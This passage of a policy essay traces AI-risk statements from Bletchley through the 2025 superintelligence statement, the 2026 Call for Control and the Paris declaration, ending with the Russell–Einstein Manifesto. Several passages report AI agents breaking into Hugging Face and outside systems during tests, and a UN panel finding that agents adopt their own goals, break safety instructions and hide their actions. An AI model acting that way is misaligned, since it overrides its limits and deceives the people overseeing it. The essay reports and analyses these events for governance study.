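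The panel's experts must report every year, whereas the IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of reports. They can also publish shorter briefs in between, although these go through less scientific scrutiny. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries but not the panel's findings. This protects the panel's scientists, but it also means that governments can't later be held to the conclusions, because none has accepted them.

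The UN scientific panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covers, from the economy and security to human rights and child safety, a much wider range than Bletchley's. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's definition of AI because he thinks it leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He expects governments to carry this omission into the policies they base on the report.

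On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it described much the same danger that delegates at Bletchley had edited out of the British draft. The delegates had described the systems of 2023 as "relatively easily controlled".

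### Platitudes and standing bodies

Critics attacked the summit as empty and narrow. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called the outcome "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". Fortune (2023) described the declaration as little more than a snapshot of what governments then understood about AI. Both descriptions are fair to the text but less fair to the summit as a whole, since the testing agreement and the scientific report were not platitudes.

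The complaint about narrowness came mostly from civil society groups, many of which had not been invited and met at the British Library instead. They raised the same worries about distraction and industry influence that critics had raised about the 2023 statement. Vice President Kamala Harris made a milder version of the argument in London that day. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, is that not "existential for him"? Ciaran Martin defended the summit but also worried about its narrowness. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while ordinary software flaws let criminals steal data on an industrial scale.

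The break-ins of 2026 have weakened this objection, because they did come from frontier models and their makers' failure to control them. The objection about who attended is as strong as before. The signers had promised to consider a broad range of partners "as appropriate", and the hosts decided that most of these groups could wait.

Defenders of the summit pointed to what would outlast the communiqué. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill (2023) distinguished the declaration's "warm words" from the institute, the report and the later summits, and thought the package was near the upper end of what anyone could have expected. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that relationships formed there might matter as much as the commitments, since many of the new digital ministers had never met. Martin argued that bureaucracies, including those of large technology companies, need deadlines.

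The declaration's defenders were largely right about the institutes and the report, which have outlasted the agreement among governments that AI safety deserved a summit. But the British institute would have existed without the declaration, and the others quite possibly would have too, which supports a good deal of the critics' case. A body can also survive for years without gaining any authority. The British institute is still a directorate of a ministry, not a regulator, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. In 2023 participants promised to return to the idea that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, but none of the three later summit declarations adopted that requirement.

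## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, asked for a stricter rule. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

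The demand is thirty words long, eight more than the 2023 sentence. It still falls well short of an operational commitment, because it does not specify who should impose the prohibition, by what date, or who would check compliance. But legislators can vote on a prohibition, which they cannot do with the "priority" the 2023 sentence called for.

### Who signed and who stayed away

The organisers again wanted to create common knowledge, this time of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed again. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry. These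 signatories span a wider political range than those of 2023, which suggests that a statement with a definite demand can still attract a broad coalition.

The list had 32,214 names when the blogger thezvi wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. It later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Totals like these show public support more than expert opinion.

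Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign the 2025 letter. Their absence is not surprising, since O'Brien (2025) described the letter as "squarely aimed at" companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. Prince Harry gave up nothing by signing, whereas Altman would have been asking governments to prohibit something his company was trying to build. His signature would therefore have been stronger evidence of concern than his 2023 one. The absence of the developers also matters politically, because Sunak had based his case for action in 2023 on their being worried.

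The post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk have all said they would slow down if they could, or wished they had more time, and that the statement asks for little more. Its author suspects that their certainty that coordination is impossible is "an awfully convenient belief". That may be unfair to someone who sincerely thinks a prohibition would fail, but that person could still sign to improve its chances.

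In July 2026 Amodei did sign a softer request, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist. So Amodei signed a statement of concern and a request to prepare for a slowdown, but not a demand for a prohibition. The wording probably explains much of this, though "Pacing the Frontier" also came out in the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when any laboratory head had more reason to sign something.

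### What the prohibition would cover

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was the statement's most careful critic. He complained that any version specific enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign". In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by Shapira, he argued that a law has to define superintelligence, and that any definition would cover systems people want. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such an AI to exist by about 2030 without threatening anybody.

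The definitions in use vary a great deal. The institute has published two. A third comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of a bill they announced in September 2026. The last two columns apply each definition to an invented system.

| Source | What counts as superintelligence | Equals ordinary professionals in most fields, but beats no expert | Beats every human at 70% of cognitive tasks, but fails at the rest |
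|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the statement | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Allowed | Allowed |
| The institute's press release | AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks" | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Prohibited | Prohibited |

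Read literally, the bill's definition might cover models that companies were already selling in 2026. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but Ball's worry about its drafting was reasonable.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied in the debate that a law need not define superintelligence. A regulator could list the harms that society won't accept, and each company would have to show independent experts that its system was unlikely enough to cause them. He compared this to nuclear reactor licensing, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime, not a ban. He also feared that industries threatened by AI would push the regulator to block it, for instance by requiring that a model cause no job losses.

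Tegmark's scheme seems easier to write into law than the statement, but few people would guess the scheme from the word "prohibition". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Other signers presumably thought it was. The statement therefore has some of the vagueness of the 2023 sentence, even though it makes a definite demand.

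The conditions for lifting the prohibition are just as open to interpretation. It is unclear whether there would be a broad consensus if four in five researchers thought a design was safe and the rest thought it would kill everyone. Most people would not board a plane if a fifth of engineers thought it would crash. But a standard that lets a small minority block development forever is hard to tell from a permanent ban. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* concludes that the statement amounts to a permanent ban because neither condition can ever be clearly met.

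Ball said he would have kept quiet about a permanent ban, but he objected to the word "until". To find out whether superintelligence is safe, he argued, someone has to build at least large parts of it, and under a prohibition only an approved group could do so, which would give that group a monopoly, possibly a worldwide one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised by the objection because he had assumed the conditions were meant to win over people like Ball.

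Defenders thought critics were asking too much of a thirty-word statement. According to thezvi, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can establish that they share a goal before working out a plan. Tegmark said that campaigners had been right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good answer to the complaint that the statement is meaningless without a definition, but a weaker one to Ball's fear of a monopoly, which concerns what would happen if the campaign succeeded.

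A specific demand can also hurt later statements. thezvi welcomed the 2023 pause letter, though he did not sign it, and now thinks he was wrong to welcome it. He writes that for years opponents used it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they all wanted that pause. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter, though it would leave most AI development alone.

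### Public support for a prohibition

The institute released a national US poll with the statement, in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A similar share, 59%, agreed with the 2023 sentence in Rethink Priorities' survey, so asking for a prohibition may have reduced public support only slightly, if at all. However, the polls used different questions and samples, and the institute was campaigning for a prohibition.

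Only 5% supported the current, unregulated development of AI. Tegmark concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, because people can reject the status quo without opposing a race, and some of the 95% may have had no opinion. The poll does show that a politician who took up the demand would not have been going against public opinion, but it cannot show that the statement changed anyone's mind, because the institute ran the poll before publishing the statement.

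### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

A month before the superintelligence statement, on 22 September 2025, three nonprofits launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people and more than 70 organisations signed. According to The Verge, the signatories included Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

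The call for red lines gave governments a deadline but, as the encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines* points out, did not commit its signers to any specific red lines. The superintelligence statement specified what to prohibit but set no date. Leaving the lines open probably made it easier for people at the laboratories to sign. It also left governments to choose the lines, which is the hardest part of the work and one they had already failed to finish once, after the Seoul summit.

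By early December 2026 governments had announced no agreement that met the call's description. Groups of national leaders issued joint texts on AI in September and November. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that on 30 November Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently come together behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI. He is unlikely to have said this if an enforceable agreement had existed. His phrase "line in the sand" slightly resembles "red line", but the idiom is far too common to count as uptake.

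The lack of an agreement does not show that the call had no effect, because governments might have done even less without it.

### From the statement to bills

The superintelligence statement's two conditions are its most distinctive feature, so a later text that repeats them is much better evidence of the statement's influence than one that only proposes a ban.

The clearest uptake of the October demand is a clause on superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute was involved in both texts, so it is largely repeating itself. But the organisations behind the declaration were new, and the unions and churches among them have members and money that a list of famous names lacks. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and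 progressive campaigners issued the declaration in March, after a meeting in New Orleans in January.

In Britain, the House of Lords discussed superintelligence several times that winter. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on 8 January 2026 by calling it the most pressing issue facing humanity, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The timing is consistent with the statement having had an effect, but the formal question for the debate instead cited a warning from the head of MI5, the intelligence service, about autonomous systems that may evade human control. When peers raised the subject again on 26 January, the government answered that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether it was achievable, in a reply reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The problem of definition, which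 Ball had used to argue against a ban, could also let ministers avoid taking a position.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The MPs and peers came from several parties, including Labour, the Conservatives and the Scottish National Party (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that bills introduced by individual members without government backing very rarely become law.

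ControlAI, a separate campaign group, was a more direct cause of this bill than the 2025 statement. It drafted the bill and published the letter to Burnham. Sobel writes that he joined more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The statement may have made some of them more comfortable about signing, but ControlAI had a proposal ready when politicians became receptive, which Kingdon thought successful advocates need.

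The bill has put some pressure on ministers. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that they were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead the first Commons debate on the subject in November. Both count as step 2 on the scale, a place on the official agenda.

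Sanders and Casar's bill goes much further than the 2025 statement. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and imprison violators for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the ban as permanent, and the sponsors' summary contains neither of the statement's conditions for lifting a prohibition. The bill's wording is therefore weak evidence that it drew on the statement.

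Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington, on 15 September, eight days before he and Casar unveiled the text. That shows contact with the movement, but the conference cannot explain the decision, because Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, had already reported on bills in both countries on 8 September. Sanders's own explanation to reporters was that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. He could have reached this view after that summer's break-ins without any statement.

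The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, which was braver than signing a statement of concern. But its two sponsors both come from the left and do not reflect the wide coalition of October 2025. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban. It praised the two lawmakers but said it wanted "a more measured approach". Stix and Maas had warned in 2021 that agreements on principle could break down in this way once someone proposed an actual rule.

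## The 2026 calls by heads of government for control of AI

On 21 September 2026, two days before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, a group of national leaders published a much milder text that won far wider support. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Its main principle is a single line: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

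On its own, that line would be as open to interpretation as the 2023 sentence, because it doesn't specify who must keep control or what would count as control. For example, someone who approves a thousand of an AI system's decisions an hour is overseeing it in some sense. But the leaders added three requests. They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory" testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to expertise. They asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

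The Call for Control is therefore clearer about who should act than the 2023 sentence, but it is still not an operational commitment. It has no dates or budget, and the signers mostly asked others to act. They even asked for mandatory testing, although they led governments, which are what make testing mandatory. An AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), said they urged "binding safety measures", which is a generous reading. Stubb also went further in his office's announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he encouraged UN members to act to create such international bodies. The text he had signed only asks them to "explore" the idea.

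Stubb's office correctly reported that 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, but press reports gave higher numbers of countries. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counted 22. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 and the European Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) had 21 in its headline and 22 in its web address. The 22 leaders included Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the Commission, and both Finland's president and its prime minister, so leaving out von der Leyen but counting Finland twice gives 21. Three of the signers, from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, were foreign ministers.

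The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most of the leading AI companies are in the first two.

### What moved the Norwegian prime minister

Støre explained his reasons before he had any success to take credit for, so his account is unusually good evidence. In an interview published five days before the launch, he told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, governments would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes him as saying it was very thought-provoking that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about their own businesses. The article names Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Støre added that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad to work out a political response.

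Sunak had given a similar reason in 2023, but only a week before a summit he had been preparing for months, whereas Støre was describing what he was doing at the time. Støre's account is good evidence that public warnings can put a subject on a prime minister's agenda (step 2), and that the prime minister then passes it on to other leaders.

Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre then texted Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, about the plan. By Støre's account, Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Emmanuel Macron of France at about the same time and had proposed a global "technology stability" body. But he could hardly have worked out in ten minutes what Støre's plan would require of Canada.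 His quick reply shows enthusiasm, but it also suggests that he would give up little by joining.

The obvious alternative explanation for the Call is the series of break-ins that summer, which the leaders mention in it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. Anthropic's last disclosure came twelve days before the Call.

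Scientists also renewed their warnings. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in early September that he thought there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported on 10 September that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

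The break-ins probably explain the timing better than any warning does. Altman and Amodei had already signed a warning about extinction in 2023, but their companies' models had not yet hacked anybody. Støre talked about the warnings and not the break-ins, but the two explanations are compatible, because a company head who says he may lose control is more convincing when his product has recently escaped from a test.

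There is little evidence that the 2023 sentence led to any of this. The Call does not mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war, and Støre did not refer to the sentence in his interview. The sentence may have helped make such warnings respectable, so that Hubinger could publish his in 2026 without ridicule, but nobody can check that.

The break-ins explain the timing of the Call better than its content. Agents escaped during tests, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have stopped them. At Bletchley in 2023, governments had already agreed on testing before release. The events of the summer seem to have given leaders a reason to ask for things their officials already wanted, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

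### The week at the United Nations

The Call was one of several appeals that week. On the same Monday, the UN's scientific panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. On Tuesday the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and Macron and Stubb argued for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

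The Security Council met on AI on Wednesday, after France pressed it to take up the subject. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, briefed its members. According to Aguirre, the three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These proposals are close to the first two requests in the Call, but that is weak evidence that the Call influenced them, because the three had only two days to read it and their companies had been discussing these measures with governments for years. The episode shows that company heads and national leaders could agree on a list of measures as long as it carried no penalties.

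Trump's rejection did more damage than the absence of most other countries, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. Støre told the *Journal* he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China did not oppose international oversight within the UN. However, China risked little by taking that position while the United States was blocking oversight.

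On the evening of the launch, an interviewer from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call like this changes. He replied, roughly, "You may well ask," and added that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

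Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought governments had more choice than that. He welcomed the leaders' appeals but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to do four things immediately:

- license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release
- make companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
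- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- shut companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements out of the market

The last item is a good reply to Micaelsen. Norway can decide what a laboratory in San Francisco may sell in Norway, even though it cannot tell that laboratory what to train. But one small country acting alone might lose access to the product. Twenty countries and the European Commission would have much more bargaining power, but they did not threaten to use it in the Call.

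### From the Call to the Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron hosted about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting's declaration lists the Call for Control among the efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

This is about as clear as uptake can be, but two things make it less impressive. The same list includes the Security Council meeting, a G7 meeting in Evian and the companies' Seoul commitments. Also, five of the six governments that signed on the day had already signed the Call, so they were largely citing their own earlier statement.

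The table sets the two texts side by side.

| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give evaluators enough access | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Common standards | Governments should develop and coordinate them | Signers will set up a common evaluation framework and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format |
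| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signers "recognize the value" of sharing information and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help |
| International institution | UN members should explore creating one | No equivalent |
| Shutting models down | No equivalent | Developers will build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use |
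| Whistleblowers | No equivalent | Governments will offer them confidential channels |

The Paris declaration is more operational because the signers make promises about their own conduct. The shutdown promise is the most concrete. It also fits the events of the summer better than anything in the Call, since it applies before a model's release, which is when the agents had escaped. The words "within their control" limit the promise, though, because a company can't shut down a copy of a model that somebody has already downloaded, and some signers, such as the French company Mistral AI, publish models for download. The developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", altering a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but did not promise to do anything about it.

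The later text is weaker on other subjects. It drops the international institution and adds two qualifications to the developers' promise on outside testing. The signers also commit themselves to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities. This commitment covers only standards that a national authority has set or recognised, so how much it requires depends on laws that many countries have yet to write.

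Even the list of urgent tasks differs between published copies. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification", but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not. None of the copies establishes a body to carry out verification.

The declaration also has no deadlines or budget. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. That gap is serious, and the Paris signers did not even promise to finish the work on limits that ministers left undone after Seoul. On the five-step scale, the declaration is at the bottom of step 3, because it starts a negotiation over a common framework but gives no institution a mandate or staff.

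### Fewer governments, but different ones

The six governments that signed on 9 November were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four research and civil society groups, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part and Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from all". Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

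Critics of vague statements would expect support to fall once a text contains promises. The number of countries did fall from twenty to six in seven weeks, but it rose to nine within a day. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explaining why. The declaration remains open to new signers, so the total on the first day depended partly on which offices had replied in time.

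Only five of the Call's twenty countries had signed the Paris declaration by 10 November. Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the fifteen that had not. Four other countries had signed it, including three large ones, Britain, France and Japan. The declaration was more specific than the Call and had fewer than half as many signatories, but four of them were G7 members, compared with two of the Call's (Canada and Germany).

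It is also hard to see which promise would have deterred the fifteen missing governments. The most demanding promises apply to developers, and most of the fifteen countries have no frontier developer. Six belong to the EU, where the AI Act already applies, and may have seen little point in another text. Others may not have been invited to Paris, or may have wanted the UN institution that the declaration dropped. Seven weeks is too short to tell these explanations apart. A better test would be to offer the same governments a vague text and a specific one at the same time.

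The companies' signatures allow a slightly better comparison. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several developers had agreed to ten broad principles for "responsible development", which grew out of King Charles's meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The signers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had also signed in Paris, and Google and Nvidia, which had not. This fits the idea that broader wording attracts more signers, though the King's invitation may also have helped.

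### What the signers did at home

Norway started the initiative, so it is a natural place to look for domestic action. Urke (2026), in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, reported on 12 October that the government was working on a new AI safety strategy. If officials began that work before September, the Call cannot have prompted it.

A month later Micaelsen and his British counterpart signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ministers agreed to explore cooperation between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway on testing and evaluating models. This is the kind of practical help requested in the Call, and it may well improve Norwegian testers' work. But the ministers described it as building on a partnership agreed in December 2024 and did not mention the Call. They also planned cooperation on defence and computing,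 and created no legal obligations.

In the week of the Call, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global deal on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. The MPs and peers who wanted a ban on superintelligence had written to him earlier that month asking for such an agreement. Their letter may have influenced him, or he may already have been planning one. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The Paris declaration did not cause this plan, because Burnham had announced it well before the meeting.

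### Human control between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed neither text, but their leaders have endorsed human control over AI in meetings with each other. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese government reported the same.

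That sentence is as short as the Call's principle and much clearer. It covers one decision that each president's own government controls, so both governments know what would break the promise. But outsiders can't inspect either country's launch procedures, and the two leaders did not arrange for anyone to do so. The United States had already promised to keep humans involved in such decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the sentence probably changed little in American practice, and its main value was that China had joined in.

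Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

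An unwritten understanding may still influence the two leaders if each believes the other meant it, but it is of little use to anyone else. The Helsinki dissidents could quote a text that Moscow had signed, whereas a general who objects to an automated strike could quote only Treasury Secretary Bessent's description of a conversation. Either government could later say that Bessent had misunderstood.

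China's wording is close to the Call's principle, but this is weak evidence that the Call influenced China, because the Chinese and American governments had both used the phrase "human control" in 2024. The wording does suggest that China stayed out of the Call for some reason other than disagreement with its principle. Trump's objection also seems narrower than his UN speech implied. He will discuss guardrails with Xi, but he opposes arrangements that would give many other countries a say over American companies. After an earlier summit with Xi in September, his administration announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The Call asks governments for shared reporting of such incidents, and the United States and China, the two most important countries outside it, had begun to arrange a version of this between themselves.

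## The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955

The AI statements are all less than four years old, too recent to show what an expert warning can do over decades. The closest older parallel is the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about the hydrogen bomb that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven people signed it, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. Nine signatories had already won Nobel Prizes, and a tenth, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, won one forty years later for work that followed the manifesto.

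### What the signers asked for

Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) is more than a thousand words long but ends with a one-sentence resolution. The signers urged governments "to realize, and to acknowledge publicly" that a world war cannot further their purposes, and therefore to settle all their disputes peacefully. They did not say how governments should settle disputes, by when, or who would check. A government could have met the first half of the request with a speech, and American and Soviet leaders made roughly this acknowledgement in 1985.

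The signers wanted to abolish war, a much larger and vaguer demand than a test ban. They would welcome an agreement to give up nuclear weapons, "though only as a first step". They doubted that a ban on the weapons would be enough, because both sides would start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as a war broke out. They did not ask for an end to nuclear tests, although *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) says they did. They mentioned the American test at Bikini only as evidence of how far radioactive dust could spread.

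Even so, the text needed three footnotes. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and a communist, specified that mankind should renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", and that all should agree to any limits on national sovereignty. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that disarmament be balanced. All three reservations concern what states would have to give up, not the resolution. This fits the argument that vague wording holds a coalition together. Russell, a staunch anti-communist, needed such wording to sign the same statement as Joliot-Curie.

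The signers also asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger. They named no date, place or source of money for this either, but they were asking people like themselves, and a few of them were willing to organise it.

### The first conference and the ones after it

McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* reports that the news that Einstein had signed on his deathbed made the launch more dramatic and increased its immediate impact, though some of the attention was unfavourable. Rotblat, who was not a neutral judge, later recalled that the manifesto had "touched a chord with the public". Newspapers around the world covered it, so it clearly reached step 1 on the scale.

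The conference took two years to arrange. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, offered to host it in Delhi in December 1956, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising ended that plan, according to The Caravan's *Editor's Pick*. The organisers also struggled to raise money. Their appeals to wealthy people brought in small contributions and outright refusals, according to an account quoted by Karnofsky (2019) in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. Then the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton each offered to pay if he could choose the location. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer, and 22 of them, including four from the Soviet Union, met at his estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, in July 1957.

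They set up a committee of five to organise more meetings. Three of its members, Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell, had signed the manifesto. Attendance had grown to 175 by the London conference of 1962, according to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018). The committee chose whom to invite and forbade participants to reveal outside the room who had said what. It also set aside small private rooms for unplanned conversations.

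Western governments at first suspected the participants of being communist dupes. The Soviet government chose its own delegates, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards. That limited what Soviet scientists could say, but it also meant whatever an American told them over dinner would probably reach the Soviet government. After a 1960 conference in Moscow, the British and American governments began to see that such a channel could be useful. People close to Western governments started to attend, among them Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Some of this interest may have been in gathering intelligence, but officials evidently thought the meetings were worth their time.

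### Pugwash and the test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963, is the usual evidence that these meetings changed policy. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

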